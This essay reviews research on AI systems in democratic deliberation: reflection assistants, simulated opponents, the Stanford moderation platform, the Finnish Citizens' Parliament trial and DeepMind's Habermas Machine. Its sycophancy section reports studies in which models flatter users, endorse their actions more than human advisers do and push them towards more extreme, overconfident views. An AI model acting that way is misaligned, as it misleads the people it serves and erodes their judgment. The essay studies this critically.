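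Across the whole sample, people who had talked to the assistant said they understood their opponents' reasons better than people who had watched the video (*d* = 0.16) or written alone (*d* = 0.17) did. They also reported more empathy for opponents than the writers did, but not detectably more than the video group. Writing alone lowered people's sense that they understood the policy and left them with slightly more extreme positions than the video did, much as replications of Fernbach's work would suggest.

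Most of these differences had faded by the end of the group discussion. The AI group still reported more empathy than the writers and felt better prepared to discuss the policy, but its advantage in understanding opponents' reasons was no longer statistically significant. Li and colleagues suggest that the assistant gave people some of the benefit of a discussion in advance, and that the others caught up during the real one.

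The figures on opinion change fit this explanation. During the seven minutes, 30% of people in the AI condition changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote and 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then changed more during the discussion. By the end, people had moved an average of 0.73 points in the AI condition, 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video, and the direction of change did not differ between conditions either. This is good evidence that the assistant didn't push people towards a particular answer on these three policies. It also means that people moved just as far without AI once they had spent ten minutes talking with two strangers.

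### The same model asked the questions and scored the answers

Gemma 4 also scored the transcripts. This is a concern because people who have just spent seven minutes with a model may pick up phrasing that the same model rates highly. Li and colleagues ran three checks:

- Gemma scored every message three times, and its group scores were very consistent (a correlation of 0.95).
- Gemini 3.1 Pro, another Google model, scored every message too. Its group scores correlated with Gemma's at 0.88.
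- Three human raters scored each of 108 messages. Their combined totals correlated with Gemma's at 0.70.

The human check matters most, because two models from one company may share biases. It supports the total score but not every component. On respect for the groups that a policy affects, the correlation between the human and Gemma scores was only 0.05, although they gave the same score to 73% of the messages that both judged relevant. The 108 messages are also too few to show whether human raters would have found the same gain from talking to the assistant.

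The gain may have another explanation. More people in the AI condition said they had looked up outside information, which the assistant suggested doing when they asked it for facts. Some of them may have argued better because they knew more rather than because they had reflected more.

### Devil's advocates, personas and reworded messages

An assistant can also argue the other side itself. Organisations have long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever that person thinks of it. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang et al., 2024) tested a language model in this role, in groups making decisions with advice from another AI system. The model challenged the majority's opinion in some groups and the other system's advice in others. Challenging the advice showed promise in helping groups judge when to rely on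 it, and the devil's advocate usually didn't make the task feel like much more work. The groups were not weighing public choices, so the study is better evidence that people will tolerate a software critic than that the critic improves political judgment.

A persona gives the opposing view a name and a life story. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) based the personas in *Agora* on real people, using an AI interviewer to record conversations with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic applicants over foreign ones. A user of Agora drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The user can click on an interviewee to hear about a minute of that person's own voice, then revise the draft and see how the predictions change.

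Ravi and colleagues tested this with 44 university students. The control group used a version that showed how support was spread but did not let them hear from anyone. Students with the full version rated their understanding of others' perspectives at 5.60, compared with 4.72 for the control group (*d* = 0.82). Their policy statements also acknowledged other views more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not justify their proposals detectably better, and the other four self-reported measures showed no clear difference.

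Both groups reached about the same predicted support, 70% to 75%. One control student described getting there by trying to "convolute the statement", whereas students who had heard the interviews tended to adjust their proposals to address particular concerns. Agora's designers would have missed this difference if they had looked only at predicted support.

Agora's main weakness is that the interviewees never see the drafts. The model's predictions matched their stated positions on the two original proposals 82% of the time, but nobody asked them about the revised ones. The software then picks clips that support its prediction. If the prediction is wrong, a user hears a real person's voice giving reasons for a position that person doesn't hold.

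Assistants can also leave the arguing to people who disagree and help them with the wording. *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle et al., 2023) reports an early experiment that paired people who disagreed about gun regulation for an online chat. In some pairs, GPT-3 offered one person alternative versions of a message before they sent it. The suggestions restated the other person's point, acknowledged it or made the message more polite, and the sender could ignore them. The suggestions improved how people rated the conversation and made them more willing to respect opponents' right to their views, but did not change their opinions about guns.

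Rewording messages interferes least with people's reasoning, because both sides choose their own arguments. But acknowledging someone's point is also evidence of having listened to it. If a landlord clicks on a suggested sentence that begins "I understand why you're worried about losing your home", the tenant may credit the landlord with having listened, even though the software wrote the sentence.

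### Sycophancy

All of these methods depend on an assistant that resists sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sycophancy arises partly because developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2026) compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than the advisers did. People also preferred and trusted the flattering answers. The study was limited to personal conduct, such as quarrels with friends.

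*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on political conversations with AI, involving 3,285 people. Brief chats with a model that agreed with them made people more extreme and more certain, while chats with a model that challenged them had the opposite effect. People enjoyed the agreeable model more and saw it as unbiased, but saw the challenging one as highly biased. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes users will choose to be challenged.

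This is compatible with the British experiment in which people learned as much from an agreeable GPT-4o as from the ordinary version. A tenant can learn the city's correct vacancy rate from a flattering assistant and still become more certain that landlords have no case.

Sycophancy would undermine each method differently. A reflection assistant that calls every answer thoughtful gives users no reason to look for a better one. A devil's advocate may concede after one rebuttal, when a real opponent would have kept arguing. A persona, such as a landlord, may become more reasonable the longer the user talks to it, and so teach the user that real landlords are easily persuaded by a polite explanation. An assistant that rewords messages could acknowledge an opponent's point so warmly that the message no longer expresses the user's disagreement.

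Li and colleagues banned their assistant from praising or validating participants so that it wouldn't simply agree with them. Most participants rated it as neutral, but this is weak evidence because Rathje's participants also thought the flattering model was unbiased. The assistant's instructions also included each person's starting position. The stronger evidence that it didn't simply agree with people is that more of them changed their ratings after talking to it than after writing alone.

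### What a simulated opponent cannot supply

A good simulated landlord can argue against a rent cap as well as most real landlords, and better than some. Unlike a booklet, it can also reply to each new argument. But it has no flat to repair or mortgage to pay, and it loses nothing if the city makes the wrong decision.

The difference between a simulated opponent and a real one matters most when people start to compromise. Suppose a tenant offers to exempt new buildings from a rent cap, and a simulated landlord accepts. No real landlord has agreed, and those in the assembly may think the exemption is useless because they all own old buildings. A real landlord can say so and give up something in return. The tenant also has more reason to look for arguments a real landlord could accept, because persuading an assembly member can change a vote.

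Real opponents also bring up things nobody thought to put in the assistant's instructions. An assistant will probably know the usual arguments about housing supply, but not that one landlord in the room has kept rents low for ten years by doing the plumbing himself. A member who hears this may have to revise their opinion of landlords as well as of rent control.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, spending seven minutes thinking about the other side before a group discussion did not make up for having nobody in the group who held that view. On a scale from 0 to 3, where 3 is the most extreme, members' positions in one-sided groups rose from 2.08 before the discussion to 2.39 after it, while positions in groups with opposing views barely changed. Members of one-sided groups who had first talked to the assistant also became more extreme. Their positions rose by 0.24, compared with about 0.35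 in the other two conditions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

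## Can software moderate a group discussion?

The assistant in Li and colleagues' experiment took no part in the group discussions, so it could not affect who spoke or which arguments came up. A moderator can affect both, and software has done some of the moderating in deliberative polls for several years.

### What a human moderator does

Moderators in a deliberative poll have a limited role. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) summarises Stanford's guidance for them. They start with introductions, encourage everyone to talk, and make sure that members talk to each other and that both sides get a hearing. They don't give opinions, add outside information, call for a show of hands, push for agreement or correct false statements. If someone in the rent-control assembly says that half the city's flats are empty, the moderator leaves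 it to another member or an expert to object.

One reason for this restraint is that participants in an online deliberation in Singapore thought the process was less fair when moderation was heavier (Perrault and Zhang, 2019, *Effects of Moderation and Opinion Heterogeneity on Attitude towards the Online Deliberation Experience*).

### Like-minded groups with and without a moderator

Two Finnish experiments tested whether discussion makes people more extreme even when there are rules and a moderator. In the earlier one, published in 2015, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä sorted people by their views on immigration and randomly assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups. Every group had a moderator and rules about respecting others and giving reasons. The like-minded groups did not become more extreme, and people who were critical of immigration became more tolerant even in like-minded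 groups.

That is the opposite of what Sunstein's law of group polarisation predicts. But every group had a moderator, so the experiment couldn't show that moderation was the reason. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Grönlund supplied the missing comparison in 2019 with the experiment on the status of the Swedish language. Like-minded groups in that experiment became more extreme only if they had neither a moderator nor rules.

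This is good evidence that rules and a moderator together can prevent polarisation, at least on one issue in one country. It doesn't show which of the two matters more. Software can display rules as easily as a person can read them out, so if the rules were mainly responsible, a program should be able to achieve much the same effect. A moderator would be harder to replace if people kept to the rules only because someone was watching.

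### How the Stanford platform runs a discussion

The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform is video-call software designed for groups of 8 to 15. More than 30,000 people had used it by the end of 2025. As Gelauff and colleagues describe it, a session goes like this:

1. **Joining.** The software assigns people to rooms at random as they arrive. They watch instructions and introduce themselves.
2. **Opening a topic.** A recorded voice introduces each proposal, and the screen shows arguments for and against it that the organisers vetted beforehand.
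3. **Taking turns.** Microphones stay off until someone presses a button to speak, which gives them 45 seconds. Anyone else who presses it joins a queue that the whole room can see. A participant can also interrupt for 15 seconds, for instance to ask what a word means, and the speaker's clock stops meanwhile.
4. **Encouraging quiet members.** Someone who hasn't spoken for about three minutes gets a private message inviting them to. If the whole room is silent for 20 seconds, everyone gets one.
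5. **Raising neglected arguments.** AI transcribes the discussion and tracks which of the vetted arguments the group has discussed least. Some of the private messages ask what the person thinks of one of these.
6. **Moving on.** Any participant can call a private vote on whether to go to the next topic. The vote passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two in favour. If the group is still on a topic after 120% of its planned time, the software closes it. The last topic ends on schedule.
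7. **Choosing questions for experts.** In the final 15 minutes, each participant can propose a question. The group ranks the questions, suggests edits and picks two. Another program then selects a set that represents the questions from all the rooms, so that a panel can start answering within minutes.

People still handle misconduct. If the software detects abusive language, it prompts the other participants to vote on whether the remark was a problem, then sends the result to a human supervisor, who can mute or remove the speaker.

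The platform gives the group tools to run itself and has no simulated moderator to comment on what people say. Other descriptions can obscure this. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* calls the system an "AI Assisted moderator", and the OECD describes the 2021 Chilean event, which appears to have run on the platform, as having an automated facilitator called Alice. "AI mediator" is even more misleading, because Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, use that term for a system that writes statements of a group's common ground, and they leave speaking time to other tools or to people.

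The developers also tried a weighted queue, which shared out speaking slightly more equally, but chose the simple queue because participants could see how it worked. Any queue can delay replies, though. If all ten people in a room want to speak, each waits six minutes and 45 seconds between turns. A landlord who answers a tenant's argument may not hear the tenant's reply until eight other people have spoken, and by then the discussion may have moved on. This delay fits poorly with Mercier and Landemore's account of deliberation, in which people examine each other's arguments.

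### The Finnish trial

The best comparison with human moderators comes from the Citizens' Parliament, a deliberative poll held in Finland over two weekends in November 2023. Grönlund, Herne and colleagues (2024), in *Eduskunnalle tukea kansalaisaloitteiden käsittelyyn historiallisesta kansalaisparlamentista*, their report on the event, describe how 671 people discussed four citizens' initiatives, two on drugs and two on fuel. Each person attended for one weekend. The organisers assigned them at random to one of three settings:

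- the Stanford platform, with no human moderator (237 people)
- a Zoom call with a human moderator (234 people)
- a hotel in Helsinki with a human moderator (200 people).

All participants got the same briefing and rules, and could ask experts questions. The same trained moderators worked online and at the hotel. They were told to step in only if the conversation stalled or if someone dominated, said nothing or was disrespectful.

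*Demokratiateemaryhmä* (Jäske, 2024), a set of slides from before the statistical analysis was complete, gives the results for each setting. The table shows average support for each initiative before and after, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Measure | Software, online | Human, online | Human, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow a trial of supervised drug-use rooms | 5.5 to 6.2 | 5.4 to 5.9 | 5.7 to 6.7 |
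| Legalise cannabis | 4.1 to 5.4 | 4.0 to 5.0 | 4.1 to 5.6 |
| Keep fuel prices reasonable | 7.5 to 7.1 | 7.3 to 5.9 | 7.0 to 5.2 |
| Abolish the extra vehicle tax on diesels | 6.2 to 5.5 | 6.2 to 5.0 | 6.0 to 4.2 |
| Correct answers on a factual quiz | 31% to 51% | 32% to 58% | 30% to 54% |
| Very or fairly satisfied afterwards | 83% | 93% | 95% |

Opinions moved in the same direction in all three settings, and people learned a lot in each. Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues had predicted in *Good deliberation regardless of mode* that the settings would not differ in opinion change or learning. The later version of that abstract, Herne and Grönlund's *Good Deliberation Regardless of Mode*, reports slight differences in the degree of change but concludes that the setting did not affect the outcomes overall.

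### How similar the results were

"Similar" fairly describes the results on drugs, where opinions moved slightly further with the software than with a human moderator on Zoom. But it overstates how close the results were on fuel prices, where support fell by 0.4 points with the software and by 1.4 with a human online.

If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible for a scale of this length, a trial of this size would have a margin of error of about 0.45 points either way on the difference between the two online settings. In practice the margin would be somewhat wider, because people in the same small group influence each other. The gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 points on drugs could therefore easily be chance, and the gap of 0.5 on the diesel tax is borderline. The gap of a full point on fuel prices is hard to dismiss as chance. The trial could also have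 missed a real difference of a third of a point on any of the initiatives.

The software may have done worse on fuel taxation because the subject was harder to discuss. Jäske says that it was technical and therefore difficult, while the drug questions were easier. A human moderator may be better at getting a confused group talking again, even when forbidden to explain anything. This is a guess, but an organiser with a technical subject should take it seriously.

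Participants in the software groups were the least likely to feel that they had been heard, that they could say what they really thought, or that they had played an important part. They also gave the lowest ratings for how well people justified their opinions, and rated the software as less even-handed than the human moderators. This last result is surprising, since the software applies the same time limit to everyone, but a visible rule may still seem unfair when it cuts someone off in the middle of a story. Even so, ratings were high and most people were satisfied in every setting.

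Some of the dissatisfaction could come from meeting on a screen. Nesta, a British innovation charity, randomly assigned 280 people to online or in-person workshops on AI in public services, with the same facilitators in both. It found no evidence that meeting in person was better. The Finnish results are more mixed. With human moderators, about the same share of people were very or fairly satisfied in person and on Zoom, but the share who were *very* satisfied fell from 70% in person to 46% on Zoom. It was 39% with the software, so moving online seems to have reduced enthusiasm more than replacing the human moderator did.

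The trial's biggest limitation is that every group had a moderator. If the mixed groups, the briefing and the experts were enough to change people's opinions, opinions might have changed just as much in groups without one. The trial would then show that moderation matters little in a well-designed event, rather than that software moderates as well as people do. The experiment on the Swedish language suggests that moderation matters for like-minded groups, but nobody has tested the Stanford platform against human moderators in such groups.

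The software groups differed from the Zoom groups in more than the moderator. They had 45-second turns, a visible queue and a different screen layout, and the trial can't separate the effects of these differences. Its published results come from surveys, the last of them immediately after the event, so they don't show whether any of the changes lasted. They also don't include scores on the Discourse Quality Index or the Deliberative Reason Index, so they don't show whether people argued equally well or whether their conclusions came to fit their reasons.

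Cost is the main argument for the software. In *671 Finns took part in the Citizens’ Parliament*, Lovio quotes Herne's view that automated discussions are viable because they are considerably cheaper. Organisers save on travel, rooms and moderators, but they must still find participants and pay them, in this case €200 each. Gelauff and colleagues add that online events lack the coffee breaks and shared meals where people get to know each other, and say they have not managed to reproduce these online.

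### Japan and Nepal

The platform's developers published an earlier comparison in 2023, in which participants in a Japanese online poll were about as satisfied as those at a previous in-person event on a similar topic. This is weaker evidence than the Finnish trial, because the two events involved different people at different times, and anyone who dislikes video calls could have declined the online invitation.

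A randomised trial in Nepal, by Mirko Reul and colleagues, compared the platform with in-person discussion of agricultural policy in May 2025. According to Gelauff and colleagues, the Finnish findings mostly held there too, even though participants had more technical problems and used an audio-only version. The platform assigned 268 people to rooms for one 90-minute session. They stayed for about 70 minutes on average, so many probably joined late, left early or lost their connection.

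The Nepalese trial was also an accidental test of a simpler system. From February 2025 to February 2026, a fault stopped the platform from showing participants its private messages, although it recorded them as shown. Participants in Nepal therefore had the queue, the timer and the agenda, but no messages encouraging them to speak or suggesting neglected arguments. If their results were close to those of people who met in person, these messages may not be essential. The messages now work again, and their effect should be easy to measure because the platform skips some at random, so researchers can compare people who got a message with people who would have got one.

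### Procedure and content

The platform mostly manages procedure, meaning who speaks, for how long and on which topic. Software that intervenes on content, by changing which reasons people hear or how those reasons are worded, can start to weigh those reasons in the group's place.

| Intervention | Example in the rent-control assembly | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a turn | A landlord's 45 seconds run out | Procedure |
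| Inviting someone to speak | A tenant who has been silent gets a private message | Procedure |
| Closing a topic | Members vote to move from repairs to evictions | Procedure, though it may cut off an argument |
| Raising a neglected argument | A member is asked about the effect of a cap on building | Content, limited to vetted arguments |
| Correcting a fact | The software gives a different vacancy rate | Content |
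| Restating a contribution | "You're worried about costs" | Content |
| Proposing common ground | The software drafts a sentence that most members might accept | Content |

The platform influences the content of a discussion mainly by suggesting neglected arguments. As safeguards, the organisers have vetted these arguments, and the member who gets a suggestion can reject or ignore it. But the software has to recognise when a group has already discussed an argument in its own words. If a tenant describes a half-finished block of flats on their street and the software fails to connect this with the effect of a cap on building, it will keep suggesting an argument that the group has dealt with. And since the suggestions are private, the other members won't know when software has prompted a remark.

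### Moderators that speak

A language model can also moderate a discussion by posting its own messages. After each message, software gives the model the conversation so far, and the model either responds or stays silent. It may ask a quiet member for an opinion, ask a speaker for a reason, ask people to be polite, or summarize the discussion. This is closer to what people imagine when they hear "AI moderator", but there is much less evidence about it.

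Early results are modestly encouraging and suggest that models can moderate competently. Researchers ran 40 half-hour online discussions about climate change, some with human or AI moderators assigned to encourage people to listen to each other. Both kinds of moderator increased listening somewhat, the AI very slightly more. In a 2025 test of written moderation, annotators slightly preferred professional moderators' comments to a language model's, though readers' preferences are only a rough guide to how a live group would react.

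Staying silent at the right times may be harder for chatbots. Developers train them to answer every message, whereas Stanford advises moderators that less intervention is better. A model that comments after every speaker makes half the contributions, and members will soon be talking to it instead of each other. A model could also spare the group a pointless argument by supplying the correct vacancy rate, for example. But chatbots made enough errors in the tests before the American midterms that some of its corrections would be wrong, and those errors would carry the authority of the chair.

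A software moderator can also fail more subtly, by reframing what people say. Moderators often restate a participant's comment, and a model's version will usually be clearer and more general. It might turn "My landlord put the rent up the week after I complained about the mould" into "concerns about affordability and housing quality", which omits the accusation that the landlord was retaliating. To object, the tenant must wait for a turn and contradict the moderator.

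Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside (2026) show in *Enhancing structured democratic dialogues* how much a rewrite can change. In 2023 they held an online dialogue among experts about protecting humanity from the harms of AI, and gave each of 12 participants a ChatGPT-4 rewrite of their own proposal. The software had prompted the model to act as an expert on AI's dangers and make each proposal more specific, measurable and relevant, with someone to carry it out. Most participants thought the new versions were better. About a third were sceptical, but still supported organisers using such rewrites.

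In the three examples that Laouris and colleagues describe in detail, however, the model did not properly include the original text of the proposal, and the researchers had to put it back. This was partly a fault in the prompt, which had not asked the model to keep the text, and a current model with better instructions would probably keep it. But the main difficulty would remain, because making a vague proposal specific means deciding things its author had not decided. If a member of the rent-control assembly says that landlords should fix their flats before raising the rent, a model could add an inspection, a deadline and a fine. The member may like all three, but the assembly would then be discussing a policy that none of its members had proposed.

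Participants in Laouris and colleagues' work at least had time to compare the two versions and choose what to keep. *Beyond Moderation* describes a system that intervenes during the discussion. AI writes consensus statements, and participants vote on them between rounds. Members of a live group have less time to notice what a statement leaves out, and the next round starts from its wording.

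## Can AI draft a group's common position without taking over its judgment?

The best-known system for writing consensus statements is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help small groups find common ground on political questions. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher whose ideas underlie the Discourse Quality Index. Critics object that the machine's users never exchange reasons with each other.

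### How the Habermas Machine works

Mediators sometimes meet each side privately before proposing a deal, which is called caucus mediation. The Habermas Machine does this in writing. In the experiments, groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately writes an opinion, about 65 words long on average.
2. A language model uses these opinions to draft 16 candidate statements for the group.
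3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, given what that member wrote.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 to get several winners.
5. Members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately writes a criticism of that statement.
7. The software drafts and selects again, this time using the criticisms too. Members rank the new statements, then choose between the best of them and the earlier winner.

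The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism.

Suppose a rent-control group consists of a tenant, someone looking for a flat, and a landlord, and the model has drafted three statements. Statement A supports a cap on all rents, B supports a cap that exempts new buildings, and C rejects a cap in favour of cash help for poor tenants. The second model predicts these rankings:

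| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | A | B | C |
| Flat-hunter | B | C | A |
| Landlord | C | B | A |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Habermas Machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. The flat-hunter and the landlord prefer B to A, and the tenant and the flat-hunter prefer B to C, so B wins both contests by two to one. When one statement beats all the others, the method picks it. It also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which is useful when a model drafts 16 statements at once.

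But the outcome depends on the predictions. If the second model wrongly swaps the flat-hunter's first two choices, C beats both A and B, and the group gets a statement against rent control. Members rank statements themselves in step 5, but they only see the ones that won a predicted vote. If the model makes the same mistake every time, members will only have versions of C to choose from.

The drafting model can also introduce its own ideas. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, describes a session on compulsory voting. The winning statement proposed that the government encourage turnout without coercion, which none of the participants had suggested. A good human mediator might do the same, but the members then approve a compromise that none of them worked out.

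### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 UK residents, most recruited through an online platform in 2023. Of these residents, 2,473 supplied data for training the models.

To compare the machine with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. The mediators got some training and a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This is a modest lead over amateurs, and the researchers didn't test professional mediators. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, but members still agreed with them more than with the human mediators' statements after the researchers adjusted for length.

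Another 155 people, who had not been in the groups, rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, although the paper's summary lists perceived fairness as one of the machine's advantages.

Members' criticisms improved the statements. In the three main rounds of testing, with 1,692 people, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. In a separate experiment, they ranked revised statements higher if the machine had received their criticisms, so they weren't just favouring the latest version.

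Members also moved closer together on the questions themselves. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the percentage-point gap between a group's two sides, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about 8 points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority raises the score by 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five groups. In one round of testing, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%.

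Agreement did not rise among 372 people who read and rated each other's opinions but got no group statement. It seemed to rise about as much when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's as when the machine's won. The increase may therefore come from a good compromise text, whoever writes it.

Although the system was designed to win members' approval, its revised statements gave minority opinions more weight than their share of the group. Tessler and colleagues measured this with software that represents the meaning of a text as numbers, which they used to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree". The average minority made up 29% of its group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. But this method measures only a statement's position, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. A statement could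 move towards the landlord by being vaguer about the cap, without including anything the landlord said about repairs. The members themselves moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Only one experiment used a representative sample. The Sortition Foundation, which recruits for citizens' assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, income and region. They discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions, without expert witnesses. Agreement rose about as much as in the other experiments, and on five questions there was some evidence that opinion shifted in the same direction across groups:

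- Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%.
- Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%.
- Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%.
- Support for a higher minimum wage and for reaching net-zero emissions rose by 8 and 5 points.

Views on Brexit didn't change. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between which way the machine's statements leaned and which way groups moved, which is some evidence against bias in the model. But every group in this assembly used the machine, so the results can't show how far people would have moved without it.

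These results are from 2023 and used DeepMind's Chinchilla, which was already an old model. Current models write much better, so 56% probably understates how well AI can now draft a statement. But better drafting wouldn't show whether the members had reasoned together. The same team ran all of these experiments, and its 2026 paper on the machine reports no new trials and leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if a real decision depended on the result.

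### The case against the machine

Critics mostly accept the numbers. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary in a computing magazine, calls the findings statistically sound but argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. The main objection can be set out as an argument:

1. In deliberation, people respond to each other's reasons.
2. People using the Habermas Machine never do this.
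3. Approving a text doesn't show that people have reasoned together.
4. Choosing texts for their approval favours wording that hides conflict.
5. So the machine may produce agreement without deliberation.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, a study of the norms built into the machine, Palomo Hernández (2025) questions the first two premises. Participants work alone, writing twice and evaluating statements twice, and the software does the rest. They cannot defend their own views or question anyone else's.

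The second premise is clearly true. The first depends on what counts as deliberation. Mercier and Landemore's definition supports it, because it requires people to examine each other's arguments. Goodin's "deliberation within" is more favorable to the machine, since members read a text that draws on opposing views and have to say what is wrong with it. Still, when a tenant complains that the statement ignores evictions, the model rewrites the text on everyone's behalf, and the tenant never hears the landlord's answer.

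None of the experiments included a conversation, so they don't show whether conversation would have worked better. According to the paper's summary, views did not converge when participants "directly exchanged views", but those participants only rated each other's written opinions.

Flechtner develops the third premise and calls the machine's result underdetermined, because the data fit more than one explanation. Members may have come to understand each other's reasons, or the machine may have produced wording that everyone could tolerate. A tenant and a landlord might both give the top rating to "rents should be fair and homes well maintained" without agreeing on anything that would help the city decide.

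Tessler and colleagues have some evidence against the second explanation. People changed their positions on the underlying question, and those who endorsed the final statement more strongly moved further towards the others in their group. It's hard to see how an empty statement would do that. But people can also move towards a group to fit in or because the text is persuasive, so Flechtner's point still holds. Flechtner suggests using a test like the Deliberative Reason Index to check whether members' preferences had come to fit their reasons.

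Flechtner also doubts that language models can predict how people will rank statements, because the models do badly at producing rankings that reflect a range of values. This objection is weaker, because the evidence comes from off-the-shelf models, while DeepMind trained its predictor on people's actual rankings. In DeepMind's tests, this small model predicted rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model without that training.

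On the fourth premise, Palomo Hernández argues that the machine requires deliberation to end in agreement and can't conclude that members' positions are irreconcilable. Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable". In Palomo Hernández's reading, he thought people must be open to agreement for a discussion to work, but they don't have to reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument by a critic named Volpe.

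The machine accounts for dissent by giving minorities extra weight, but it always returns a winner. Even if members rate that winner poorly, the result can't be "we don't agree." An easy remedy would be to set a minimum level of approval, below which the group gets no common statement.

Two of Palomo Hernández's criticisms do not apply to the 2024 system itself. The first is that its idea of fairness is utilitarian, because it picks the statement with the highest average predicted agreement. A 2022 predecessor did this, but the 2024 system uses a ranked vote in which stronger feelings carry no extra weight. The second is that AI set the agenda, because a model generated the questions and DeepMind's researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. That was part of the experimental setup, and Palomo Hernández acknowledges that a group could bring its own question.

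### The designers' defence

Tessler and colleagues give their fullest defence in their 2026 paper. They first presented it in April 2025, before Palomo Hernández and Flechtner had published, so it doesn't answer them point by point.

Tessler and colleagues say they deliberately did not address the quality of the information behind people's opinions. The machine combines opinions fairly but does not assess them, so if all five members of a group believe that half the city's flats are empty, the statement may repeat that claim. The machine was also not designed to collect the opinions. They see it as one part of a larger process in which expert testimony, a briefing or another assistant would inform people first.

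They also define common ground more loosely than their critics do, as propositions that people accept for a discussion without necessarily believing them deeply. The machine's statements are proposals that people can revise or reject.

Fishkin describes a trilemma between three democratic goals. Everyone should count equally, as many people as possible should take part, and participants should think carefully, but most methods achieve only two of these. A referendum offers equality and mass participation without much deliberation. An open online forum may have participation and deliberation, but organised or confident people dominate it. A deliberative poll has equality and deliberation but includes only a few hundred people.

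An AI mediator could relax the limit on numbers, because a model can read 1,000 opinions in one go and no human mediator could do this well. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this creates new difficulties for the other two goals:

- **Equality.** The second model has to predict everyone's preferences equally well. It may do worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views, and their predicted votes would then be wrong more often. Showing members these predictions would let them correct mistakes. People could also exaggerate their views to pull the statement their way.
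- **Deliberation.** A text that 1,000 people can endorse may be short and bland. Nobody can easily check whether it reflects opinions that people actually gave, either.

Their most concrete proposal is to merge statements in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would draft a statement of common ground for each table, then for each cluster of ten tables, then for all ten clusters together. Residents could read the statements from each stage and see at which stage a point was dropped.

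Each merger can also drop a minority's view. Suppose 100 small landlords sit one to a table and all want an exemption for people who let a single room. If each table's statement leaves this out as one person's concern, a view held by a tenth of the residents will be missing from the second round. The extra weight the machine gives to minorities would help, but DeepMind measured that in groups of five, not through three rounds of merging.

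The defence works well for an assembly that has heard evidence and argued for several weekends, because its members know what they think and why, and can tell when a draft misrepresents them. It works less well for thousands of people who have never met, because the machine would do most of the weighing between their views, though its ability to handle large numbers is most valuable there. The machine eases the trilemma only if the additional participants also deliberate, and reading a statement and writing a criticism of it involves only limited deliberation.

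### Designs that leave more work to people

The model could record disagreement as well as agreement. Tessler and colleagues suggest statements of the form "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". For example, the rent-control group might agree that tenants need protection from sudden increases, but disagree on whether a cap would stop landlords from doing repairs. This would give members a clear question to ask their experts, and it is closer to meta-consensus than a compromise is. But the group would give up a recommendation that the city could adopt immediately. Members would also have to check that the model had identified the disagreement correctly, since the landlord's real objection might be to price limits of any kind.

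A group can also treat the AI's text as a draft to be changed. Tessler and colleagues propose that a human facilitator edit drafts before the group sees them, but this mostly moves the judgment from the software to the facilitator. It would be better to let the members amend or reject the draft themselves, because they would have to give each other reasons for keeping or cutting a phrase. This takes hours instead of minutes and isn't practical for groups larger than an assembly. The first draft would probably still shape the outcome, because people find it easier to edit a text than to notice what it leaves out.

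Polis, an online platform for large consultations, maps participants' opinions instead of drafting a common text. Participants write short statements and vote on other people's. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements the groups agree and disagree on. *Habermolt* (2026) contrasts this map with the single statement that the Habermas Machine produces.

Suppose 100 residents vote on two statements about rents, and the software finds a group of 70 who mostly side with tenants and a group of 30 who mostly side with landlords.

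| Statement | Agree in group of 70 | Agree in group of 30 | Agree overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cap every rent in the city" | 63 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 66% |
| "Inspect a flat before its rent goes up" | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60% |

An ordinary poll would rank the cap first. The map shows that the cap divides the city, while most people in both groups support inspections.

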